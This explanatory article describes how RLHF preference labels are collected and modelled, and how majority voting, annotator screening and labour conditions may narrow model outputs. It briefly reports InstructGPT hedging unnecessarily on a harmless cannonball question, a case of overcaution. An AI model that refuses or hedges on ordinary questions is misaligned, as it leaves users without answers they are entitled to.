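# Crowd-sourced preference labels in RLHF and the narrowing of model outputs

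## How language models are trained on human comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their responses. A company pays workers, known as annotators, to compare responses. It then fits a second model to predict which response an annotator would choose, and trains the language model to write responses that the second model scores highly. OpenAI used the method to turn its GPT-3 model into an assistant in 2022, and most chatbots since then have been trained with it or a similar method. Models trained this way tend to give less varied responses than the models they started from.

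In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) gave 15 recent models the prompt "Write a metaphor about time" 50 times each, and a river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers.

The people who rated the models' answers might be the reason the models converge on the river as a metaphor for time. Annotators may prefer familiar images to strange ones. Or they may disagree about metaphors, and the minority's choices may be lost when the company pools everyone's labels. Training may also amplify a mild majority preference far beyond what any annotator intended. But the river is among the oldest metaphors for time, going back at least to Heraclitus, so a model could have learned it from ordinary text before any annotator rated its answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) reported the same convergence earlier and left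 its cause open. To tell these explanations apart, one has to know where in training the annotators' judgements are used.

### From base model to assistant

Training begins with a base model, which learns to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of documents. Given an instruction, a base model may continue the text instead of following the instruction. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a French prompt asking for a short story about a frog who travels through time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 replied with three more story assignments, while InstructGPT, the assistant OpenAI built from GPT-3, wrote the story.

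The next step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which annotators write good answers to a set of prompts and the model learns to imitate them. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, and the SFT data covered some 13,000 prompts. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) points out that a model trained by imitation puts some probability on every kind of answer in its examples, including the poor ones. It is also often easier to get people to judge an answer than to write an excellent one.

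Developers collect preference labels by having an annotator read two responses to the same prompt and record which is better. Ouyang and colleagues sped this up by having each annotator rank between four and nine responses at once, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs, for about 33,000 prompts. Stiennon and colleagues, who were training models to summarise Reddit posts, had annotators mark on a nine-point scale how sure they were that one summary was better, but their training formula used only which summary won. The next stage of training uses a list of wins and losses, without the annotators' reasons and usually without how strong their preferences were.

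### From many labels to one score

A reward model turns this list into numbers. Developers typically take a copy of the SFT model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and train it to give higher numbers to the responses that annotators preferred. The Bradley–Terry model supplies the link between numbers and choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each label is −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), which is large when the loser outscores the winner. Because the predictions depend only on the gaps between scores,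 adding ten points to every response changes none of them. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to choose a zero point, and they used the average score of the annotators' own demonstrations.

The formula assumes that each response has one underlying score. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, describe two ways real choices break this assumption. Preferences can run in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Annotators can also disagree. A 70% predicted probability that A beats B corresponds to the same gap between their scores whether each annotator chooses A 70% of the time or 70% of annotators always choose A and the rest always choose B.

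Disagreement among annotators can get lost in two separate places, which are easy to confuse because both can fairly be called "averaging."

When several annotators judge the same pair, the company can merge their votes by keeping only the majority's answer. Stiennon and colleagues tried this on part of their data, and taking the most common of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. But they usually had no votes to merge, because they collected a single label per comparison in order to get through more comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues did the same for most of theirs, to save money.

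Fitting the reward model also combines different people's preferences. Even if each pair has only one label, the labels come from many people, and the reward model gives each response a single score. Suppose that 70% of annotators prefer a river metaphor to one about a thief, and that many comparisons like this are each labeled by a different annotator. The best-fitting gap between the two scores is about 0.85, which makes σ equal to 0.7. The minority's labels keep the gap from growing larger. Now suppose that the company instead labels each pair by a majority vote of three randomly chosen annotators. The river wins 78% of these votes, so the best-fitting gap rises to about 1.29. With very large panels, the river would win almost every vote, and the merged labels would contain almost no evidence that some people preferred the thief.

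Fitting a model to the labels without merging them therefore preserves disagreement, but only in aggregate. The pooled score works much like a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how often, on average, each beats the others. Ouyang and colleagues doubted that the average annotator was always the right target. For example, when a text mainly affects a minority group, one might want to give that group's labels more weight.

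### Training against the score

None of this has changed the language model yet. That happens in the reinforcement learning stage, where the model writes responses to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm raises the probability of the kinds of response that scored well. InstructGPT went through this stage with about 31,000 prompts and no new human labels. The objective is to maximise

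expected reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

The expected reward is the average score of the model's responses. The KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, usually the SFT model, and is zero if they haven't moved. It is calculated by taking the logarithm of the ratio of each response's new probability to its old one, then averaging over responses that the trained model writes.

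The weight β sets how strongly the model is penalized for diverging from the starting model. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the model from collapsing onto a single kind of response, and it keeps the model's outputs close to the sort of text the reward model was trained on. In three of their runs with the same reward model and the same starting model, halving β from 0.10 to 0.05 increased the final divergence fivefold, from 3.8 to 19.0, while a setting of 0.07 gave 9.4.

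This objective has an exact solution. The best possible model gives each response a probability proportional to

starting probability × exp(reward / β)

A response that the starting model rarely gave can become common if its score is high enough, and a smaller β makes differences in score matter more. The formula does not require the model to reproduce the spread of opinion among annotators. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) defend this kind of selection with the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. They argue that a good model should be able to identify the misconception but should not assert it in half of its answers. This argument is strong for facts but much weaker for metaphors, because a metaphor such as the thief is not a mistake that training should remove.

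Rafailov and colleagues also found a shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), by rearranging the solution to express the reward in terms of the best model. Up to a constant for each prompt, the reward of a response is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one. They put this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula, where the constant cancels because the formula uses only the difference between two rewards. The result depends only on the language model's probabilities and the annotators' choices, so developers can train on the labels directly, without building a separate reward model or generating new responses during training.

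DPO still fits a single set of scores to everyone's labels, so it pools annotators just as a reward model does. In practice, it also keeps the model less close to the starting model. Raheja and Pochhi note that DPO enforces the KL limit only at the exact solution, not during training, which makes overfitting easier. Preference tuning is the general name for RLHF, DPO and similar methods, whether people or AI systems supply the labels.

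Newer recipes add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a stage that needs no annotators. A program checks the answer, for instance by comparing a mathematical result with the known one or by running code, and the outcome is the reward. The Allen Institute for AI has released versions of its open model family OLMo 2 from each step, in the order base, SFT, DPO, RLVR. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) uses these versions to compare the stages. Olmo 3, the successor to OLMo 2, keeps that order for its main versions.

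Olmo 3 also relies less on people in the earlier stages. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) describes its training recipe in detail. Two other language models wrote the roughly 2.3 million worked examples in the SFT data for Think, the reasoning version. For the Instruct version, GPT models judged some of the preference pairs. The RLVR stage has no KL penalty. Human preferences may still influence the model indirectly, through what the other models learned from their own annotators. But if a model trained this way keeps returning to the river, one cannot assume that its annotators taught it to.

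### What counts as variety

Output variety can mean at least three things. Variety within a prompt is how much a model's answers differ when it gets the same prompt repeatedly, as with the 50 metaphors. Variety across prompts is how much its answers differ from one prompt to the next. A model that gives every story the same kind of ending, whatever the subject, has little of this variety. Variety across models is how much one model's answers differ from another's.

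Variety within one model's responses to a prompt can exist without variety across models, and vice versa. If each of 15 models always used a different metaphor from the others, each model's responses would show no variety, but there would be a great deal across models. If all 15 drew at random from the same large set of metaphors, each model's responses would vary, but a user would gain nothing by switching models.

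Researchers also measure variety in several ways. The simplest is to count distinct word sequences. Karouzos and colleagues count the distinct sequences of one to five words in a set of outputs and divide by the number expected from random draws. This measures wording and can miss repeated ideas. On a story-writing task, the Think model scored higher on this measure than the base model, even though its stories were more alike in meaning.

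Researchers use sentence embeddings to compare the meanings of texts. An embedding model converts a text into a long list of numbers that can be treated as a direction in space, and texts with related meanings have similar directions. The cosine similarity of two texts is 1 if the directions coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. One minus the similarity gives a distance, and the average distance over all pairs of outputs is a common measure of variety. A similarity of 0.7 does not mean that two answers make the same point, because sharing a topic and a format already accounts for much of the similarity. Schaeffer and colleagues found a median similarity of about 0.11 between answers to different prompts, but of 0.70 to 0.72 between answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt.

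Another approach is to sort the outputs into groups by meaning and count the groups. An algorithm can find clusters among the embeddings, but the count depends heavily on the algorithm. On the same sets of metaphors, Schaeffer and colleagues found 22 to 41 clusters per topic with one method and 6 to 17 with another. A person or a language model can instead read each text and label it. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) labels stories that begin "Once upon a time" and calculates the entropy of the labels, which is high when the stories are spread evenly over many labels.

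Raising e to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of groups. Four equally common metaphors have an effective number of 4. Three metaphors with shares of 80%, 10% and 10% have an effective number of 1.9, because the two rare ones add little.

The Vendi score applies the same idea without sorting outputs into groups. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) defines it so that a set with a score of m is as varied as m completely dissimilar items. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) describes the calculation, which starts from a table of the similarities between every pair of outputs. One rescales the table so that its diagonal sums to 1, finds its eigenvalues (which then also sum to 1), and raises e to the power of their entropy. For n outputs, the score ranges from 1, when all are identical, to n, when all are completely dissimilar.

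The Vendi score depends on the similarity measure used to compute it. If a river metaphor and a thief metaphor have a cosine similarity of 0.7, the eigenvalues of their normalized similarity matrix are 0.85 and 0.15, and the Vendi score is about 1.5, although a reader would count two ideas.

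## The companies and workers that supplied the labels

To turn a base model into a product, companies paid workers to write example answers for supervised fine-tuning, compare outputs to produce preference labels, and label toxic text so that software could learn to filter it.

If annotators' tastes narrowed what models write, the number of annotators and each one's share of the labels matter. OpenAI and Anthropic published much of this information about their early assistants. In both cases, a few dozen people did most of the labeling.

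### Filtering toxic text

GPT-3 wrote fluently, but it was hard to sell because it was prone to violent, sexist and racist remarks. It had learned from hundreds of billions of words of internet text, far too many for people to check by hand. OpenAI therefore trained a detector on labeled examples of toxic text and built it into ChatGPT to catch such text before users saw it. The detector could also remove toxic text from the training data of later models. In a TIME magazine article, *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, Perrigo (2023) investigated where the labeled examples came from.

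Starting in November 2021, OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages to Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing firm with an office in Nairobi. About three dozen Sama employees worked on them in three teams, which dealt with sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour under contracts worth about $200,000 in total. The employees took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, when the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52. Three of them told Perrigo that Sama expected them to process 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift. All four employees he interviewed said that reading the passages had caused them lasting mental harm, and that counseling sessions were rare and unhelpful.

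Sama gave different figures of 70 passages per shift and pay of $1.46 to $3.74 an hour after tax. It said the $12.50 also covered its premises, benefits and supervisors, and that workers could see licensed therapists at any time. OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. Sama stopped the work eight months early, citing a separate OpenAI project to collect images. OpenAI's instructions for that project had mentioned illegal categories, which OpenAI called a miscommunication. Employees said their managers had instead blamed TIME's earlier article on Sama's moderation work for Facebook. Most of the team moved to lower-paid projects, and some lost their jobs.

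The labels in this work differed from RLHF preference labels, although the two are often discussed together. Sama workers recorded whether a passage belonged to a forbidden category. They did not judge which of two acceptable answers was better. A filter trained on such labels blocks some outputs and leaves the rest unchanged, so it does not make a model more likely to compare time to a river than to a thief.

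The categories still required judgement. One worker asked OpenAI whether a story counted as sexual violence if a character's consent was ambiguous, and the documents Perrigo saw contain no reply.

### Small crowds at OpenAI and Anthropic

For InstructGPT, OpenAI found its 40 or so contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labeling company. OpenAI chose them using a test of how they handled sensitive material and how closely they agreed with its researchers. Ouyang and colleagues kept the team small because it was easier to stay in close contact with a few people who did the job full-time.

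Nineteen of the contractors answered an anonymous survey. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, or about four, four and three people. Roughly three quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. Most were content with the job, and about 90% agreed that the pay was fair, though nearly a third found the task repetitive.

OpenAI's customers influenced the data too. They submitted about 80% of the prompts for which contractors ranked responses, while the contractors wrote most of the prompts used for SFT. The customers were an unusual group, since OpenAI admitted them from a waiting list that started with its own employees. More than 96% of the data was in English. Over half of the customers' prompts asked for free writing or brainstorming, tasks that can have many good answers.

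Ranking four to nine responses for each of 33,000 prompts produces roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs, minus any ties. With 40 annotators, each person would average at least 5,000 pairs, so one contractor's habits could affect thousands of labels.

Other companies copied the method because of its results. Annotators preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to a GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks such as summarising a given text, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of its answers, against 41% for GPT-3. Training InstructGPT took labels from a few dozen people and less than 2% of the computing that OpenAI had spent on training GPT-3.

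Anthropic's first large dataset came from a similarly small group. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) began with US-based workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. About 20 of these workers produced roughly 80% of the data. The researchers read these 20 workers' conversations, picked the best writers, and added freelancers from Upwork to form a core of about 30 "select" workers, roughly half from each site. The Mechanical Turk half usually made 80–85% of the core group's weekly comparisons because that site paid by the task, which rewarded speed. Anthropic tried to pay everyone well above California's minimum wage.

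Workers on this project held conversations with the model and, at each turn, chose the more helpful and honest of two responses. In a separate task, they tried to provoke the model into harmful behaviour and chose the more harmful response, so that training could steer the model away from such responses. Anthropic collected about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. Each label recorded only the judgement of the worker who held the conversation.

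Bai and colleagues mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and hoped that the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for the lack of checks on individual labels. But a crowd's average is reliable when it combines many independent judgements, because individual quirks then cancel out. If 20 people supply four fifths of the labels, each accounts for about 4% of the dataset, and collecting more labels from the same 20 does not reduce the influence of their quirks.

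For comparison, *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a public website where visitors vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Between April 2023 and January 2024 the site received about 240,000 votes from more than 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. The visitors were self-selected and, like Anthropic's workers, did not represent humanity as a whole (77% of their conversations were in English), but no single visitor's taste could have much influence on the results. OpenAI's earlier summarisation project was at the other extreme, with so few contractors that Stiennon and colleagues thank them by name.

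Anthropic also discarded some evidence that more than one answer could be acceptable. Its workers marked how strongly they preferred one response over the other. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) notes in a survey of developers' data practices that the company kept only comparisons with a preference above the weakest setting. It then treated the remaining preferences as equally strong. The instructions had told workers to use the middle of the scale when two responses were equally good or bad. Dropping such pairs is reasonable if the aim is a clean signal about quality, but it meant that the reward model was trained on few pairs of different answers that a person had judged about equal in quality.

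### A million comparisons at Meta

Meta collected labels on a larger scale for its Llama 2 models. *Llama 2* (2023) reports 1,418,091 comparisons, which annotators made in 14 weekly batches. Each annotator wrote a prompt, read two responses from different versions of the model, chose one, and marked it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better. Meta needed new batches because the model kept changing, and a reward model becomes less accurate on text unlike its training data.

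Unlike Anthropic, Meta kept the weak preferences and used the strength of each preference in training. It subtracted a margin m from the gap between the two scores, so that the penalty for each label became −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser) − m). The margin was larger for stronger preferences, which pushed their scores further apart. The helpfulness model predicted annotators' choices 81% of the time when they had marked a response as significantly better, but only 55% of the time, little better than chance, when the difference was negligible. Some of those near-ties may reflect differences in taste and others carelessness, but one label per pair isn't enough to tell which is which.

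Meta's annotators also wrote example answers, but the company stopped after collecting 27,540. Its researchers had examined 180 examples and found that the fine-tuned model's answers were often as good as those written by people, so they moved effort from writing answers to comparing them.

When annotators compare answers instead of writing them, they can no longer introduce ideas that the model would not have produced. If both responses describe time as a river, the annotator cannot choose one that describes it as a thief. Anthropic partly eased this limit by letting some of its Upwork workers edit a response and counting the edited version as the winner, but this affected less than 10% of the data from its final round of collection.

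Meta left out every comparison in which an annotator had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one. To test the finished model's safety, it had three annotators judge each response and used the majority vote. On a benchmark of toxic text, the share of toxic outputs from the largest model fell from 24.60% before fine-tuning to 0.01% after. The share of truthful and informative answers on another benchmark rose from 50% to 64%.

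Meta trained Llama 2's reward models on comparisons from its own annotators and about 1.5 million more from public datasets. Just over a million of the public comparisons came from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The safety reward model also used all of Anthropic's harmlessness data. *Decoding Alignment* reports that Anthropic had first trained its own reward models on comparisons from StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, using users' upvotes as the sign of preference. The rival companies' models therefore learned partly from the same people, many of whom had never worked for an AI company.

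### The labeling firms and their terms of work

A few intermediaries grew very large on this business. Scale AI claims to have a pool of more than 700,000 people with university degrees. Surge AI, which Edwin Chen founded in 2020, had about 110 employees in 2025 but had contracted with over a million annotators. Mercor began in 2023 as a recruitment site for engineers and switched to training data after AI developers kept asking it for professionals. Investors valued it at $10 billion in 2025. The figures for Scale's and Surge's worker pools include everyone the firms can draw on, but a single dataset may come from a few hundred people or fewer.

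Fortune (2026) found Mercor advertisements offering from $10 an hour for bilingual experts to $150 an hour for finance experts. Mercor says that it pays an average of $86 an hour and about $2 million a day in total, and that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. If these figures are right, workers receive an average of less than $500 a week, or between five and six hours' pay at $86 an hour.

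Less specialised workers earn much less per hour. A branch of the Communications Workers of America and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 for the union's report *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. The median respondent earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. A quarter relied on public assistance, and 23% had health insurance from their employer. Two thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks to appear, and only 30% of respondents were paid for this time. A union's survey may attract people with grievances, and 160 is a small sample of a very large workforce.

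In the survey, more than half of the workers who had a target time for each task said it was often too short to do the task accurately, and 87% of respondents said they regularly received tasks they had not been adequately trained for. Annotators in a hurry may well judge by what they can see quickly, such as a confident tone or a familiar phrase, although the survey did not test this.

Professionals on better hourly rates describe similar pressure. Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers for The Verge and New York Magazine, in *The laid-off lawyers and PhDs training AI to steal their careers*, which 凤凰网 (2026) published in Chinese translation. One, a writer the article calls Katya, had lost her previous work to automation. She joined a Mercor project that stopped after two days. On a later project, managers announced new tasks in a chat channel at half an hour's notice, and workers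 dropped whatever they were doing to claim them. Her next job was harder and paid $8 an hour less. Nearly everyone Dzieza spoke to said requirements grew, time limits shrank and pay fell as a project went on.

Mercor tracked these workers with a program called Insightful, which recorded their activity to the second and could lead to deductions for idle time. One television writer feared being removed from the project, so he switched the program off while he read his instructions and worked unpaid whenever he ran over the time limit. The companies say they need such software to record hours accurately and to prevent workers from cheating by using AI.

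Labeling companies have reason to worry about cheating because they sell human expertise. One retail specialist's job was to write requests that a model would fail. After her time limit fell from eight hours per task to five and then to three and a half, she turned off the monitoring and asked Copilot and ChatGPT what requests would make them fail. She then asked another chatbot to make the result sound more human. Data that a company buys as a professional's independent judgement may therefore already contain patterns from a chatbot's output.

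A proposed class action filed in California in May 2025 alleges that Surge AI wrongly classified annotators as independent contractors. No ruling or settlement had become public by November 2026.

### From ratings to marking criteria

By 2025 the AI companies wanted a different product from these firms, detailed marking criteria known as rubrics that state what a good piece of work must contain. Dzieza reports that models trained on general ratings had become good at sounding clever but were often too unreliable for serious work. Software was the exception, because a program can test whether code runs. No comparable test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so the companies have paid professionals to write rubrics.

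In a typical task, a lawyer or consultant writes a realistic request, often one that the current model fails. The same person or a colleague then lists the criteria for a good answer and writes an ideal answer that meets them. Some projects also ask for the reasoning behind each step, in the style of a chatbot thinking aloud. Other workers then grade the criteria, or use them to grade the model's attempts. In the most elaborate version, teams act out a business for days. To create material for later tests, one team produced the emails, minutes and forecasts of an imaginary mining company considering a move into data centres.

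Firms have extended the approach to work in which taste matters. In the Conversations with Tyler episode *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, Mercor's chief executive explains why the company pays poets $150 an hour to grade poems and why AI developers need rubrics more than raw text. He and the host, economist Tyler Cowen, also discuss whether to "enshrine the aesthetic standards of past eras" rather than today's.

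A preference label records one person's choice between two particular poems, while a rubric can apply one person's criteria to every poem the model writes for that prompt, perhaps thousands. If two poets would have written different criteria and the company asks only one, the model gets a single standard and the data never records their disagreement. A rubric does have one advantage over a comparison, because it can explicitly require originality. A poet could write "avoids stock images such as the river", and a poem with that cliché would lose marks even if every other attempt contained it.

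AI systems have taken over much of the comparing, including for some of Olmo 3's preference pairs. In 2022, Anthropic published a method for training models to be harmless using AI feedback. The judging model follows written instructions, much as an annotator would. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) reproduces several sets of these instructions. One describes the model as an expert rater of harmful responses and requires a yes or no answer. Another gives it two answers to a question from Reddit and has it choose the one readers would be more likely to upvote. The label in the Reddit case is a prediction of what most readers would choose, so an accurate model would always pick the majority's favourite, as a very large panel would by majority vote.

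People without specialist credentials still do a lot of rating. After her first project ended, Katya assessed conversations between a chatbot and real users, many of whom seemed to be practising English in Malaysia and Vietnam. She scored how well the chatbot followed instructions and whether its tone was right. Other workers check whether generated images match their prompts, or mark to the millisecond when each speaker in a recording starts and stops. Futurism quotes a video editor who had spent six months captioning and rating clips for Mercor. A worker in the union's report rates search results for Google. The companies still pay people to judge a model's tone, although programs can now check much of its mathematics and code.

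## How instructions, screening and voting produce agreement

Companies that buy preference labels want them to be consistent, so they give annotators written criteria, test them before hiring, check their work, and sometimes merge or discard their labels. Each step can remove both careless mistakes and real differences of opinion before anyone trains a model.

### Written criteria and hiring tests

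For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI told annotators to judge whether an answer was helpful, truthful and harmless, and explained what each word meant. A helpful answer, for example, used clear language and did not assume that "football" meant the American game. They told annotators to put helpfulness first when labeling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. An annotator who saw the same pair of answers at both stages could therefore follow the instructions correctly and choose a different winner each time.

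At least one of these rules seems to have affected what the model wrote. Ouyang and colleagues instructed annotators to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and they suspected this was part of the reason InstructGPT sometimes hedged unnecessarily. When a user asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately. If they were right, hiring annotators with more varied tastes would not have fixed this, because they would all have applied the same rule.

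Researchers can also convey a standard through examples. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an earlier OpenAI project, annotators from Scale AI read a passage of fiction and picked the most "positive and happy" or the most "vividly descriptive" of four possible continuations. The written instructions did not fully define either phrase, so the researchers added about 50 comparisons they had labeled themselves. An annotator who found spare prose more vivid than ornate prose could see from the examples whether the researchers agreed.

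The stated purpose of a task can change the labels. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which some people judged whether an outfit matched a description, while others judged whether it broke a dress code that banned outfits matching that description. The second group was less likely to report a violation than the first was to report a match. InstructGPT's annotators could not see where a customer would use an answer, so they had to guess what was at stake.

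OpenAI also selected people who already agreed with its researchers. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model answers, and the researchers looked for at least 75% agreement with their own judgements on both tasks, though they did not apply the cutoff rigidly. Candidates then wrote replies to delicate prompts, and the researchers looked for an average grade of at least 6 out of 7. OpenAI also wanted a team that could recognise offensive material about many groups. It could not legally hire by demographic, so it asked candidates which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge.

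The annotators who passed this screening for InstructGPT agreed with one another less often than a group that took no test. The screened annotators agreed 72.6% of the time. The untested group, which OpenAI hired from the same suppliers and which produced no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. The margins of error are about 1.5 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. One possible reason for it is that the test rewarded agreement with the researchers rather than with other annotators. The question about cultural groups may also have brought in people with more varied views.

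Ouyang and colleagues also checked whether their reward model had learned the quirks of particular people. They split the annotators into five groups, trained on four, and predicted the fifth group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for annotators whose labels were in the training data. The small drop suggests that the annotators had much in common, but everyone in the experiment had passed the same hiring test. The unscreened group also strongly preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, but this is weak evidence about taste, since an assistant that follows instructions easily beats a model that often ignores them.

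### What an agreement rate can reveal

Two people choosing at random will agree half the time when there are two answers, and a quarter of the time when they pick the best of four. The table therefore compares published agreement rates from three OpenAI projects by the fraction of the distance from chance to perfect agreement that each rate covers.

| Who agreed with whom | Task | Agreement | Chance | Distance from chance to perfect |
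|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers with each other, 2019 | Best of four | about 60% | 25% | 47% |
| Researchers with annotators, 2019 happy stories | Best of four | 38% | 25% | 17% |
| Researchers with annotators, 2019 summaries | Best of four | 46% | 25% | 28% |
| Researchers with each other, 2020 summaries | Better of two | 73% | 50% | 46% |
| InstructGPT's screened annotators | Better of two | 72.6% | 50% | 45% |
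| InstructGPT's unscreened annotators | Better of two | 77.3% | 50% | 55% |

The researchers designed these tasks and had every reason to take care, yet their agreement was less than halfway between chance and perfect. Much of the disagreement in preference data therefore cannot be due to lazy or confused workers.

The same agreement rate can reflect different patterns of disagreement. Annotators would agree 72.6% of the time if they split about 84 to 16 on every pair of answers, or if they were unanimous on 45% of the pairs and evenly divided on the rest. In the second case, neither answer would be better for people in general on more than half of the pairs, so a model could give either one without disappointing more people.

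### Test questions, rejected work and disputed items

Once annotators start work, companies check them in two main ways, which Coyne (2026) describes in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. They compare annotators' answers with "gold-standard" answers that the designers supply, and they measure how well annotators agree with each other. A company can hide questions with gold-standard answers among the ordinary ones, so annotators who cannot tell which questions are tests have a good reason to answer all of them as the researchers would.

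Hidden tests work well when the right answer is obvious, but good annotators can fail them when the questions are matters of taste. In the 2019 project, an annotator who matched one researcher's choices as often as another researcher did would still have got four in ten test questions wrong.

Annotators can lose pay for disagreeing. In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers on data annotation. They cite studies in which workers on platforms such as Mechanical Turk said that subjective answers were unwelcome, because a client could refuse to pay for work that departed from the instructions and the worker could face penalties across the platform. Munir and colleagues conclude that clients manufacture consensus "through the refusal to pay for dissent". The incentive is plausible, but the review covers all kinds of data labeling, and interviews with workers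 cannot establish how many chatbot preference labels have changed because someone feared losing pay.

In a study of social media posts from vulnerable communities in Chicago, which Munir and colleagues also discuss, students and community members labeled the same kind of posts for aggression. The community members flagged more posts, partly because they wanted to protect their neighbours, while the students consistently underestimated the aggression. If a company had used the students' labels as its answer key, it would have counted the community members' additional flags as errors and could have penalized the annotators who knew the communities best.

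Fleisig and colleagues trace this error to two meanings of "bias." An annotator whose labels are far from the average is biased in the statistical sense, but isn't necessarily prejudiced or careless. They cite a study in which machine learning practitioners could not tell minority opinions from noise.

Companies still need quality control because some annotators click at random. They can put less pressure on annotators' opinions by using test questions so clear that no reasonable person would disagree, looking for implausibly fast work, or checking whether an annotator answers closely related questions consistently. For its first large dataset, Anthropic banned a small number of people for very poor work but did not filter workers by how often they agreed with anyone.

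A company can also discard the items its annotators disagree about. According to Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, developers commonly filter out such items or give them less weight. This raises a dataset's agreement rate without changing any annotator's judgment, and it removes the examples that would have shown that people liked both answers.

### When more votes help and when they mislead

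The best argument for merging votes applies to questions with a right answer. Suppose that annotators are checking whether a summary contains an invented fact, and that each of them is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. A majority of three is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

If each annotator is right 60% of the time and they err independently, a majority vote is right 64.8% of the time with three annotators, 68.3% with five and 84.6% with 25. The figure approaches 100% as the panel grows. This result, known as Condorcet's jury theorem, explains how a company can get good labels from mediocre annotators.

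The theorem applies only if annotators are right more often than wrong. If each had a 40% chance of being right, the majority vote of 25 annotators would be right 15.4% of the time. Their errors must also be independent. Annotators who have studied the same guidelines and worked examples may all make the same mistake, and adding more annotators trained the same way will not correct it.

Now suppose that annotators are comparing a river metaphor with one about a thief, and that 60% of people prefer the river. The arithmetic is the same, but neither choice is correct. A majority vote among 25 annotators would choose the river for 84.6% of such pairs, even though 40% of people prefer the thief. The table shows the resulting labels and the gap between the two scores that would best fit them under the Bradley–Terry model.

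| Annotators voting on each pair | Pairs labeled "river" | Best-fitting score gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 0.41 |
| 3 | 64.8% | 0.61 |
| 5 | 68.3% | 0.77 |
| 25 | 84.6% | 1.70 |

With majority voting, larger panels overstate agreement more. If the company keeps every vote instead, the river's share stays at about 60% and the gap at about 0.41, however many people it asks. The extra votes just make these estimates more precise.

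Merging also makes the data look more reliable. Two people drawn at random from this population would agree 52% of the time, but two panels of 25 would agree 74% of the time. A company that judged its data by how often panels agreed would see a large improvement, even though people's preferences had not changed.

Discarding disputed pairs can have an even larger effect. Suppose five people judge each pair and the company keeps only the pairs on which at least four agree. It would discard 58% of the pairs, and the river would win 79% of the rest, compared with 68.3% under a majority vote of five.

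How much this matters depends on how many votes a company collects for each comparison. InstructGPT and OpenAI's 2020 summarisation project had only one label for most comparisons, so voting could not have exaggerated the majority's preference there. Voting can still inflate the results that researchers report, however. In the 2019 project, a model won a test passage if at least two of three annotators preferred its continuation. By this measure, the model trained to write happy stories beat the original model on 88% of passages. If opinion had split the same way on every passage, it would have needed only 78% of the individual votes to reach that figure.

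### What the annotators are there to do

Whether merging votes is a mistake depends on what the votes are for. Coyne, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, distinguishes three roles annotators can play.

In the role Coyne calls extension, annotators answer as the model's designers would if they had time to judge every case themselves. The designers may choose people who think as they do, and overrule them when they are wrong. Disagreement is mostly error about what the designers want, so a majority vote is usually good enough. Coyne puts InstructGPT in this category. Its researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences", and the hiring test fits that aim.

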